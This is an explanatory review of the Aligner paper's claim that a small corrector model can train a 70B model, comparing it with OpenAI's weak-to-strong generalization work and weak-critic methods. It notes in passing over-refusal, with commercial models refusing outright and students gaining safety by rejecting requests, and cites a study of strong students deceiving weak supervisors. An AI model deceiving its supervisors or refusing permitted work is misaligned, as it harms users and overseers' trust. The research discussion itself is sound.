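# Aligner and the claim that a small corrector model can train a 70B model

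## What Aligner does and what weak-to-strong generalization means

Aligner is a small language model that takes a question and another model's answer and writes a corrected answer meant to be more helpful and less harmful. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) used these corrections to train larger models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. After training, that model beat its earlier version by net margins of 8.2% on helpfulness and 61.6% on harmlessness. The researchers called this result weak-to-strong generalization.

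Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough guide to a model's size. Aligner-13B, the corrector in the 70-billion-parameter run, has 13 billion parameters, and Aligner-7B, which appears in most of the other experiments, has 7 billion.

Three training methods come up throughout this work. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given target answers by raising the probability it assigns to them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of several answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns by reinforcement to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but no reward model. It directly trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected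 one.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

All three methods assume a supervisor who can write a good answer or at least recognise one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when that assumption fails. Their example is a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, and no human could reliably check whether the code is safe or follows the instructions. To study the problem with existing models, the OpenAI team used a small language model in place of the human and a much larger one in place of the superhuman system.

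They first fine-tuned the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for some task and collected its predictions on new examples. They then fine-tuned the large model, the student, on those predictions, errors included. Finally, they fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels instead, to measure how well it could do with good supervision. They called that score the strong ceiling.

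Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a student model performs better than the weak supervisor whose labels it learned from. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a theoretical study of linear regression, defines it as the student having strictly lower error than the supervisor. The definition does not depend on how the student performed before it saw any weak labels.

It is not obvious why this should happen, since training pushes the student to match the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that with infinite data, simple fine-tuning should produce perfect imitation and no gain. They hope for a gain because pretraining has already given the large model a good grasp of many tasks, so the weak labels only need to draw out abilities it already has. Limited data may also help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026)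 analyses a case in which teacher and student are linear models of the same class, and the student, trained on a finite number of the teacher's labels, cannot copy the teacher exactly.

To measure how far a student gets, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}$$

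Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 70%, and the large model trained on correct labels 85%. The gap between the supervisor and the large model is 25 points, and the student has closed 10 of them, so the PGR is 10/25, or 0.4. A student at 60% would have a PGR of 0, and one at 85% would have a PGR of 1. If the student dropped to 55%, below its supervisor, the PGR would be −0.2. Calculating the PGR requires all three scores, measured on the same scale.

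The results varied widely by task. On 22 language classification datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model of roughly GPT-2's level supervised it. An extra loss term, which rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions even where they contradict the labels, raised that to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modeling, where the model predicts which of two chat answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Reward modeling is probably the closest of the three tasks to what Aligner does, so the high classification figures are a poor guide to what to expect from a corrector.

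Researchers still use PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student with a half-billion-parameter supervisor. Two of the human authors had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23; the agents reached 0.97 within five days. But Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that one of the agents' best methods brought no statistically significant improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, so a high PGR for one pair of models may not carry over to another.

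### How Aligner learns to correct

The supervisor in the OpenAI experiments labels each example from scratch, while Aligner revises an answer from another model, called the upstream model.

To build the training data, Ji and colleagues took 27,000 questions from public sources, such as the Stanford Alpaca instructions and ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. They generated answers with open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then rewrote the answers according to a set of principles, keeping the relevant content of any answer that already met them. After filtering, 50,000 triples remained, each containing a question, an original answer and a correction.

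Aligner learns from these triples by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\left[\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_o$ the original answer and $y_c$ the correction. $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of these triples, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the average over it. $\mu_\phi$ is Aligner, with parameters $\phi$, so $\mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)$ is the probability that Aligner assigns to the correction given the question and the original answer. The negative logarithm is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

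Aligner's training is ordinary SFT with a longer input. Standard SFT trains a model to produce an answer from a question. Aligner's input is an instruction to edit a question-answer pair to make it more helpful and harmless, followed by the pair, and the target is the corrected answer. Ji and colleagues describe the difference as one changed line of code.

The upstream model's parameters appear nowhere in the loss, and a short derivation explains why. Write $\pi_\theta(y_o \mid x)$ for the probability that the upstream model gives the original answer. The probability that it gives $y_o$ and that Aligner then turns $y_o$ into $y_c$ is the product

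$$\mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\,\pi_\theta(y_o \mid x)$$

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the upstream term does not depend on $\phi$, so it drops out of Aligner's training. (Strictly, the probability that the two models together output $y_c$ is the sum of this product over every answer the upstream model might have given, and the recorded answer supplies one term.) Aligner therefore needs only the text of an answer, and can correct a model such as GPT-4 whose parameters are not public.

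Ji and colleagues also tried a warm-up phase, in which Aligner learns to copy by training on triples whose target is the original answer. It then trains on the real corrections and learns how they differ from the original answers. The idea comes from residual networks, an image-recognition design in which each block of layers passes its input along unchanged and learns only what to add to it. The researchers tested warm-ups on 2, 10, 20 and 50% of the 50,000 triples and got the best results with 20%. They wrote that the right proportion is hard to determine and that they usually skipped the step.

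Ji and colleagues expect a small model to be enough because they think correcting an answer is easier than writing one. The upstream model has already answered the question, so Aligner can focus on what is wrong with the reply. If that holds, the corrector need not grow with the upstream model. Training it would also take fewer resources. For a 70-billion-parameter upstream model, they put the training resources for DPO at 16.67 times those for Aligner-7B, and for RLHF at 30.7 times.

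In one of the paper's examples, a parent has caught a daughter watching videos on her tablet after forbidding her to watch YouTube. The original one-sentence answer advises the parent to take the tablet away as a punishment. Aligner-7B's correction acknowledges the parent's anger, suggests an honest conversation about why the rules matter, and proposes a way for the daughter to earn back her tablet time.

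The correction is kinder and more detailed, but it keeps almost nothing of the original. It replaces one sentence with five and changes the advice. A single example proves little, but in such cases the corrector comes close to writing its own answer, so the argument that correcting takes less ability than writing is weaker.

### Two uses of the corrector

The simplest way to use Aligner is to have it rewrite each answer from the upstream model before the user sees it. The upstream model doesn't change, but every question requires running a second model.

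Ji and colleagues tested Aligner-7B this way on 11 models, among them GPT-4, Claude 2 and the chat versions of Llama 2. The questions came from two sets designed to provoke harmful answers, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, with 700 from each. GPT-4 served as judge, with human annotators checking its verdicts, and compared each answer before and after correction, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The reported percentages are net win rates:

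$$\text{net win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{wins} + \text{losses} + \text{ties}} \times 100\%$$

For GPT-4's own answers to the BeaverTails questions, the corrected version won on helpfulness 284 times, lost 154 times and tied 259 times, which gives +18.6%. This figure measures how often the judge preferred one version to the other, not how large the difference was, so it does not mean that the answers became 18.6% more helpful.

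The size of the gain depended heavily on the upstream model. Averaged over the two question sets, Claude 2 gained 63.9% on helpfulness. Ji and colleagues attribute gains of this kind to the commercial models' tendency to refuse outright, which leaves room for Aligner to add an explanation or safer advice. Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, gained 58.9% on harmlessness. Llama2-70B-Chat already had extensive safety training, and Aligner-7B changed its scores only slightly, by −0.7% on helpfulness and +3.3% on harmlessness.

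In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Ji and colleagues report a mean helpfulness gain of 68.9% across the 11 models. This cannot be the average gain on the two safety question sets, which is 21.9% (27.6% on BeaverTails and 16.1% on HarmfulQA). The 70-billion-parameter experiment used the safety questions, so 21.9% is the helpfulness figure to compare it with. The abstract also gives a harmlessness gain of 22.8%, but the individual results for the 11 models average 23.8%. The discrepancy looks like a slip.

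Aligner's other use is to produce training data. Ji and colleagues ran it over a collection of answers and kept the corrections as weak labels, meaning training targets written by a weaker model. They then fine-tuned the larger model on these labels. The fine-tuned model answers without the corrector, so it needs no extra computation per question.

A single test question can therefore have three answers. Answer A is the upstream model's own, answer B is A after Aligner has corrected it, and answer C comes from the student with no corrector attached. The results for the 11 models compare B with A. They are evidence that a small model can improve a larger model's output while attached to it, but they don't show what the larger model would learn from the corrections. The claim of weak-to-strong generalization depends on answer C, which comes from the second use of Aligner.

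## Whether the result counts as weak-to-strong generalization

The 70B student's gains of 8.2% on helpfulness and 61.6% on harmlessness come from comparing answer C with answer A, but Burns and colleagues define weak-to-strong generalization as the student beating its weak supervisor. Ji and colleagues came closest to testing this in an appendix to the first version of their paper, from February 2024, which compared the students' answers with the corrected ones.

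### The students against the corrected answers

Ji and colleagues trained students of three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. These are their net win rates against answer B, averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA:

| Student | Helpfulness, C against B | Harmlessness, C against B |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | −15.1% | +5.4% |
| 13B | −10.4% | +4.1% |
| 70B | −53.1% | +8.9% |

All three students' answers were a little safer than the corrected answers but less helpful. The loss in helpfulness was by far the largest for the 70B student, the one in the paper's abstract. It lost about four helpfulness comparisons for every one it won, with 140 wins, 121 ties and 438 losses on one question set and 108 wins, 39 ties and 553 losses on the other.

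Attaching the corrector to the 70B model without further training gave net gains over answer A of 38.3% on helpfulness and 58.6% on harmlessness. Training the 70B model on corrections therefore kept all of the harmlessness gain but little of the helpfulness gain.

If answer B stands for the supervisor, the 70B student failed the test on helpfulness and passed it on harmlessness. The pass is somewhat suspect because, as Ji and colleagues note, a model can become safer simply by rejecting requests. A student that learned to refuse and then refused more often than the corrector would also be safer and less helpful. Counting the refusals in B and C would show whether that happened. Burns and colleagues also warn that pretraining text already contains human examples of the behavior researchers want, which may make that behavior artificially easy to draw out. Refusing a dangerous request is probably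 one of the easier behaviors to draw out.

Ji and colleagues used a different criterion in the appendix, where they count the training as a success when C beats A. They connect the experiment to iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for improving a model in rounds. In each round, the model produces better answers with help than it could alone, then trains on those answers. Here Aligner provides the help. For that purpose, it is sensible to check whether C beats A, because if it does, the next round starts from a better model.

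But the next round also has to produce better training answers than the last. Ji and colleagues tested this by having Aligner correct the student's answers, which gives a fourth answer, D. They report that D did not beat B on every measure. One round of training improved the model, but it did not reliably improve the answers Aligner produced by correcting the model's output.

The best defence of the weak-to-strong claim is that answer B is too high a standard for the 70B student to have to beat. In the OpenAI experiments, the weak supervisor was scored on work it did without the strong model. Answer B begins with a draft from the 70B model, so it reflects the abilities of both models. A closer equivalent would be what Aligner-13B writes without that draft, for example when it corrects an answer from another 13B model. The 70B student might well beat that, but Ji and colleagues never tested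 the small model alone, so the claim remains open.

### Who wrote the training answers

Whether B is a fair stand-in for the supervisor also depends on the students' training data, which Ji and colleagues describe in two incompatible ways.

Ji and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how they made the training labels. According to a footnote to their results table, the questions came from Aligner's own training set, Alpaca-7B answered them, and Aligner-7B corrected the answers. But the main text says the data is based on the upstream model's output, and a diagram in the paper likewise shows Aligner turning the strong model's response into a training label. The footnote also conflicts with the table's 70B row, where the heading names Aligner-13B as the corrector. The contradiction remains in a revised, anonymous version submitted to the machine-learning conference ICML, which describes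 the corrector as revising the stronger model's response but keeps the old footnote.

If the footnote is right, small models wrote everything the 70B student learned from. This would be a purer case of weak supervision than the rest of the paper suggests, and quite close to the OpenAI design. But answer B would then be the wrong comparison, because it starts from a 70B draft and none of the training labels did. The right comparison would be between the student's answers and Aligner's corrections of Alpaca-7B's answers to the same test questions. Ji and colleagues did not make that comparison for the 70B student. The student might have won easily, which would be a real instance of weak-to-strong generalization.

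If the strong model wrote the drafts, as described in the main text, then answer B comes from the same procedure as the training labels, and the 70B student's helpfulness was well below that of its supervision.

The size of that shortfall is weak evidence about which drafts the student was trained on. A student trained on corrected 70B drafts should write answers fairly similar to B, so the judge should have found the two close. A net loss of 53.1% is easier to explain if the student had learned to write like a corrected Alpaca-7B while B started from a 70B draft. But by the same logic, the 13B student should have lost by more than the 7B student, and it lost by less.

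For the 7B student, the two descriptions agree because Alpaca-7B is itself the upstream model, so Answer B is the right comparison under either one. The student lost to Answer B on helpfulness and narrowly beat it on harmlessness. But the student is no larger than Aligner-7B, so even a clear win would not have shown that a weak model can train a stronger one.

The 7B figures in the appendix also don't match those in the paper's main table. In the appendix, the corrected answers beat Alpaca-7B's originals by 6.2% on helpfulness and 64.6% on harmlessness. In the main table, Aligner-7B's corrections of the same model's answers gain 36.5% and 58.9%. The appendix figures almost match the main table's entry for Aligner-13B, 6.0% and 64.6%. Ji and colleagues may have used the larger corrector in this comparison or copied the wrong row.

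A copying error looks somewhat more likely. The 7B student beat answer A by 14.0% on helpfulness but lost to B. If B had beaten A by only 6.2%, the student would probably have beaten B too. A margin of 36.5% for B over A would make the three comparisons consistent. This does not prove an error, since a judge's preferences can be inconsistent across pairs.

The OpenAI design also differed in that its weak supervisor labeled only new examples. If the footnote is right about the questions, Aligner wrote labels for questions it had already trained on three times. Alpaca-7B was also one of the eight models that supplied original answers for Aligner's training set, so for some question-answer pairs Aligner may have been partly reproducing a correction by GPT-4 or a human annotator. Its training labels would then be better than the corrections it writes for new questions, and answer B would understate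 the quality of the supervision.

### How weak the supervisor was

Aligner-13B is far smaller than a 70B student, but it was trained on corrections from much stronger sources. Ji and colleagues report that GPT-4 wrote 43.19% of them, human annotators 27.10% and Llama2-70B-Chat 6.69%.

These figures add up to 76.98% because they are shares of the raw corpus, and the paper's flow chart shows that filters removed the other 23% before the corrections were written. GPT-4 wrote about 56% of the corrections, people about 35% and Llama2-70B-Chat about 9%. A final filter then cut the 57,000 examples to 50,000.

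One could therefore describe the experiment as distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the behavior of a more capable one. Aligner learns GPT-4's standards for a good answer and transfers them to the student. Llama2-70B-Chat, which wrote some of the corrections, has as many parameters as the largest student. On this view, the small corrector is an intermediary, and the actual teachers are at least as strong as the student.

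The annotation instructions given to GPT-4 focused on removing harm, which may partly explain why the students gained so much more on harmlessness than on helpfulness. Ji and colleagues told GPT-4, which wrote more than half of the corrections, to neutralize harmful content, add no new information and change as little as possible. Human annotators first wrote a harmless response and then a correction that was also meant to be helpful.

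The distillation objection has a good answer, however. If good training data disqualified a supervisor, the original weak-to-strong experiments wouldn't count either, because Burns and colleagues also trained their weak supervisors on correct labels. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), a study of whether strong students deceive their weak supervisors, likewise trains its weak teacher on human-annotated data. A small model can learn from excellent examples and still make many mistakes. Whether it is a weak supervisor depends on how well it performs after training, since the student is trained only on the small model's outputs.

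That answer requires measuring the supervisor's performance, because its size is a poor indicator of it. In *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), which used a vision model as the student, the PGR was substantial when the supervisor already performed close to the student's ceiling and limited when the supervisor lagged behind. Two supervisors that both count as weak can therefore give very different results.

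A small model can also be a better supervisor than a much larger one. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) used OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, to give preference feedback to students with 1.3 to 13 billion. It compared supervisors from OPT-125M to GPT-4 and found that their size made less difference than one might expect. In some cases OPT-125M's feedback was better than GPT-4's. The paper's explanation is that OPT-125M was trained for the specific task, while GPT-4 relied on a prompt.

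Aligner may be a similar case. It had been trained on tens of thousands of safety corrections, while the 70B upstream model had been trained to follow instructions but had no safety training. The 70B model was therefore arguably weaker than Aligner on harmlessness when the experiment began. Using a specialized model to teach it a new skill is useful, but does not resemble a human supervising a system that already understands the task better than the human does.

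A more informative test would look for cases where the student generalizes to topics outside its supervisor's knowledge. *Super(ficial)-alignment* describes the hoped-for effect as a strong model applying the goal it has learned to areas that it understands and the weak model does not. For example, if the small corrector does not recognize the name of a dangerous drug and leaves a harmful answer about it in place, but the student declines the request, the student has generalized. Averages over 1,400 questions cannot separate such cases from a general increase in caution.

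### The missing ceiling and the judge

To calculate a PGR, Ji and colleagues would have needed to fine-tune the 70B model directly on the corrections by GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and the human annotators, and use the result as the strong ceiling. That run would also have helped with the distillation question by showing how much of the signal was lost in passing through Aligner.

The Aligner paper includes a similar experiment, run for another purpose, that compares Alpaca-7B fine-tuned on the 50,000 original corrections with the unmodified Alpaca-7B plus Aligner. In the NeurIPS version, Aligner's corrected answers beat the fine-tuned model's by 23.1% on helpfulness and 0.4% on harmlessness. The 7B student, which learned from Aligner's labels, did better against corrected answers, losing by 15.1% on helpfulness and winning by 5.4% on harmlessness. If the corrected answers were the same in both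 comparisons, Aligner's labels were at least as good for training as the original corrections. This may be the paper's most favourable evidence for the method, but it is indirect, it depends on the uncertain 7B figures, and the student is no larger than its corrector.

For the 70B student, a rough calculation shows how much depends on the ceiling. Treat each system's net win rate over answer A as its score, take answer B as the supervisor, and write $S$ for the unknown ceiling:

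$$\text{PGR}_{\text{helpful}} = \frac{8.2 - 38.3}{S_{\text{helpful}} - 38.3} \qquad \text{PGR}_{\text{harmless}} = \frac{61.6 - 58.6}{S_{\text{harmless}} - 58.6}$$

On helpfulness, the PGR is negative for any ceiling above the supervisor's 38.3. On harmlessness, it is positive, but its size depends heavily on the ceiling. A net win rate cannot exceed 100, so the PGR is at least 3.0/41.4, or about 0.07, and it would be 1 if the ceiling were 61.6. These values are only illustrative, because net win rates are not scores on a fixed scale.

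The nearest substitute for a ceiling is Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own safety-trained version of Llama 2. Against Llama2-13B-Chat, the 13B student lost by about 11% on helpfulness and won by about 21% on harmlessness. The 7B student lost to Llama2-7B-Chat by about 30% and won by about 17.5%. (The headings of the table's two average columns are the wrong way round, as the results for the separate question sets make clear.)

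The 13B result is respectable for a student that learned safety only from Aligner's labels. However, Llama 2 Chat cannot serve as the ceiling, because Meta trained it with different data and methods, including RLHF. A student also beat Llama 2 Chat by 21% on harmlessness, so on that measure at least, Llama 2 Chat does not mark the limit of what the model could do.

All of these numbers depend on GPT-4's judgments, and GPT-4 also wrote more than half of the corrections. If its judgments are biased toward its own style, they will tend to favour both B and C over A, because Aligner and the students learned that style from it. This could inflate the headline gains. The bias is less likely to explain the 70B student's loss to B, since GPT-4's corrections influenced both answers.

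Ji and colleagues told GPT-4, the judge, to disregard safety when judging helpfulness, but the test questions are mostly requests for harmful material, so a full and dangerous answer can count as the more helpful one. They also told GPT-4 to avoid ties wherever possible, so slight preferences count as much as large ones.

Human checks offer only limited reassurance. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 gave a verdict with its reasoning, and annotators then verified it. Ji and colleagues report agreement rates of 80 to 85%, but these are between quality inspectors, crowdworkers and the research team. None measures how often GPT-4 agrees with someone who has not seen its verdict.

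In the NeurIPS version's more direct comparison, people and GPT-4 rated the same systems and found similar gains. For Alpaca-7B's harmlessness, the gain was 65.3% in GPT-4's ratings and 62.2% in the human ratings. The comparison covers Aligner-2B, a still smaller corrector, attached to four upstream models. It supports GPT-4's verdicts on B against A, but it includes no answers from the students.

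## How the authors and other researchers have treated the claim

Ji and colleagues made weak-to-strong training central to their February 2024 paper on Aligner. Its subtitle was *Achieving Efficient Alignment through Weak-to-Strong Correction*, its abstract reported the 70B student's gains, and a main section covered the experiment. By June they had changed the subtitle to *Efficient Alignment by Learning to Correct* and removed the 70B student from the abstract. The NeurIPS version has the experiment in an appendix.

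The NeurIPS version omits the table comparing the students' answers with the corrected ones. It shows that the 70B student improved with training, but not that its answers were less helpful than the corrected ones.

### What changed between versions

The 68.9% helpfulness figure for Aligner-7B first appears in the June 2024 abstract. It matches the average of the corrector's gains on two test sets unrelated to safety: 82.5% on emotional messages that call for an empathetic reply and 55.2% on dialogue summaries.

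The caption of the appendix's results table may also mislead readers about the 70B run, because it credits the result to Aligner-7B rather than Aligner-13B.

Ji and colleagues also describe weak-to-strong generalization in two different ways. In an appendix to the first version, they describe it as enhancing a strong model's abilities "beyond those of the weak model", which is close to the OpenAI definition. In the later appendix, they describe it as using signals from weak models to improve strong ones. A student that beats answer A meets the later description but might not meet the earlier one.

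The Aligner paper also argues that its design has an advantage over OpenAI's, in which a weak model writes the labels from scratch. A strong model that imitates those labels too closely can end up performing no better than the weak one. Labels made by correcting the strong model's own answers should carry less of that risk, as long as the corrector leaves the good parts unchanged.

This is a sensible reason to train on corrections, but it makes beating answer A a poor test of generalization. If B is better than A, a student could beat A by B's full margin just by copying B perfectly.

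The choice of training method mattered a great deal too. Besides SFT, Ji and colleagues tried RLHF and DPO on the 7B and 13B students, treating each correction as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. These are the students' net win rates against answer A, averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA:

| Student | Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | SFT | +14.0% | +63.7% |
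| 7B | RLHF | −38.9% | +62.6% |
| 7B | DPO | −51.3% | +57.1% |
| 13B | SFT | +28.4% | +59.6% |
| 13B | RLHF | +21.6% | +43.9% |
| 13B | DPO | −9.6% | +68.4% |
| 70B | SFT | +8.2% | +61.6% |

Every run made the student safer, but three of the four RLHF and DPO runs made it less helpful. Ji and colleagues attribute the lost helpfulness to cautious answers with little information. They suggest that RLHF's two-stage training adds noise. Such noise can't be the whole explanation, because DPO has no reward model and did worse than RLHF on helpfulness at both sizes.

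### The multi-round experiment

In the revised paper, the main section after the correction experiments covers repeated rounds of RLHF and DPO. Ji and colleagues start from the familiar problem that a reward model learns from a fixed collection of answers, while the language model's answers change as it trains. After a few rounds, the reward model may be scoring answers quite unlike those it learned from, and its errors build up. The language model might, for example, learn to write longer answers whether or not they are safe.

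Aligner can create new preference pairs by correcting the language model's current answers and pairing each original with its correction. This keeps the training data closer to what the model writes.

Ji and colleagues compared two pipelines for running three rounds of RLHF and DPO on Alpaca2-7B, a Llama 2 base model that they had fine-tuned on Stanford Alpaca's 52,000 instructions. In the ordinary pipeline, they directly used preference data from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset. In the alternative, they used the same data to train an Aligner for each round, then trained the model on the Aligners' corrections. They report that the alternative improved both usefulness and safety, while the ordinary pipeline improved only usefulness.

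This is hard to reconcile with the table above, where a single round of RLHF or DPO made the 7B student much less helpful. The two experiments used different base models, Aligners and preference data, and any of these differences could explain the discrepancy.

Training a new Aligner for each round may have been important, because a second round with the same corrector would have improved the student little. In the first version of the paper, Aligner's corrections did little to improve the answers of the 7B student trained with SFT. On BeaverTails, the judge rated the student's answer and its correction as tied on helpfulness in 604 of 700 comparisons, and as tied on harmlessness in 665.

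Ji and colleagues describe the multi-round method in the abstract as "breaking through the model's performance ceiling". The comparison with ordinary multi-round training is useful, but it does not show where the model's ceiling is. An experiment on a 7B model also cannot replace the 70B run as evidence that a small corrector can train a much larger model.

### Weak critics instead of weak correctors

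Some outside coverage adopted the original framing. A post in the AI Safety Papers newsletter, *'Aligner', Debate, and the Unknowable*, introduced the paper under its first title as "a new form of Weak-to-Strong" and reprinted the abstract. It also described the work as an attempt to automate alignment research, a much broader goal than training a model on corrected answers.

More substantial research has the weak model comment on answers instead of correcting them. Ji and colleagues had suggested training a separate critic of this kind and combining it with Aligner. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested weak critics without a corrector. The weak model comments on the strong model's answer, and the strong model rewrites it. Their review of weak-to-strong methods does not mention Aligner, but their experiments also concern using a weak model to improve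 a stronger one.

The first version of the Aligner paper already included some evidence for having the stronger model do the rewriting. Ji and colleagues prompted models to revise their own answers, using a prompt from Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles. Llama2-70B-Chat gained 48.5% on helpfulness and 9.0% on harmlessness this way, whereas Aligner-7B had barely changed the same model's scores.

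Self-revision worked much less well for Alpaca-7B, which gained 24.1% on harmlessness by net win rate but lost 20.0% on helpfulness. (A later version of the paper appears to print this loss without its minus sign.) The small Aligner model also improved answers that Llama2-70B-Chat had already revised, by another 28.5% on helpfulness and 1.8% on harmlessness.

Jin and colleagues first tested their critics without training the strong model. Write $S$ for the strong model, $W$ for the weak one and $x$ for a question. Each attempt $i$ then has three steps:

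$$a_i = S(x), \qquad c_i = W(x, a_i), \qquad r_i = S(x, a_i, c_i)$$

The strong model writes an answer $a_i$, the weak model writes a critique $c_i$, and the strong model uses both to write a revised answer $r_i$. The critique might only point out that the reasoning is incomplete or that a boundary case needs checking, and it need not contain the right answer.

Jin and colleagues tried this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. On both tests, the strong model was Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and the critic was a 3.8-billion-parameter version. They also used 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with Qwen3 models of 8 and 1.7 billion parameters. With 16 attempts, a question counts as solved if any of the final answers is correct.

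| Benchmark | Attempts | Strong model alone | With weak critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1 | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 16 | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval | 1 | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| IFEval | 16 | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME | 1 | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| AIME | 16 | 86.7% | 90.0% |

With a single attempt, only the IFEval gain is large. The AIME gain is two problems out of 60. On GPQA, the critic helped more with 16 attempts, but each question has only four options, so the score could rise just because the answers became more varied. Each attempt with a critic also requires two answers from the strong model. On AIME, eight such attempts solved 85.0% of the problems, slightly fewer than 16 attempts by the strong model alone.

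To test how much critique quality mattered, Jin and colleagues deliberately reused bad critiques, choosing, where possible, ones that had led the strong model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. With 16 attempts, these critiques eliminated the gain on GPQA, leaving the score at 83.3%. On IFEval, the score was still 88.0%, about 10 points above the strong model alone.

Much of the IFEval gain may therefore come from giving the strong model a second attempt, whatever the critic writes. A comparison in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique would help test this, but Jin and colleagues did not include one.

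The AIME results also offer some support for Ji and colleagues' practice of comparing a student with its earlier self. The weak critic solved only 40.0% of the problems on a single attempt, while the strong model solved 71.7% without help. If a model already outperforms its supervisor before training, outperforming it afterwards would not show that the training helped. Comparing the model's score with its own earlier score is more useful. Aligner needs both comparisons, because it is not clear that the 70B model was better than the corrector at safety before training.

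### Training on the critiques

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to work without the critic. At each stage of training, the current model answered a question, the weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique was relevant and useful.

The teacher in this method is a frozen copy of the strong model that can see the critique. The student is the same model without the critique. For an answer in progress, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for what comes next:

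$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\longrightarrow\; \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})$$

Here $f$ is the critique, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer written so far, and the arrow points from the student to its target. The strong model wrote the answer itself, and the critique only changes how the teacher would continue it at each point. After an update, the strong model writes new answers and the critic comments on them. Jin and colleagues report that performance improved over successive rounds on reasoning and alignment benchmarks.

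Using a weak model as a critic gives it much less control over the student than training on Aligner's corrections does. An Aligner student learns to reproduce the corrector's text, including any loss of detail, while a student trained with a critic learns from a stronger version of itself. If the 70B Aligner student became less helpful because it was imitating a weaker model, using a critic might avoid that problem.

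The correctness check seriously limits the argument for weak supervision. Jin and colleagues want to supervise models on tasks where reliable labels may be unavailable, but their filter requires knowing whether the revised answer is right. That is easy to check for a competition problem with a known solution, but the supervisor cannot check it for the million lines of code in Burns and colleagues' example.

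Aligner needs no such check when it writes training labels for a student, but it had stronger help earlier, when it was trained on corrections from GPT-4 and humans. Neither project has yet shown that a weak model can provide the whole training signal for a much stronger one on open-ended questions.
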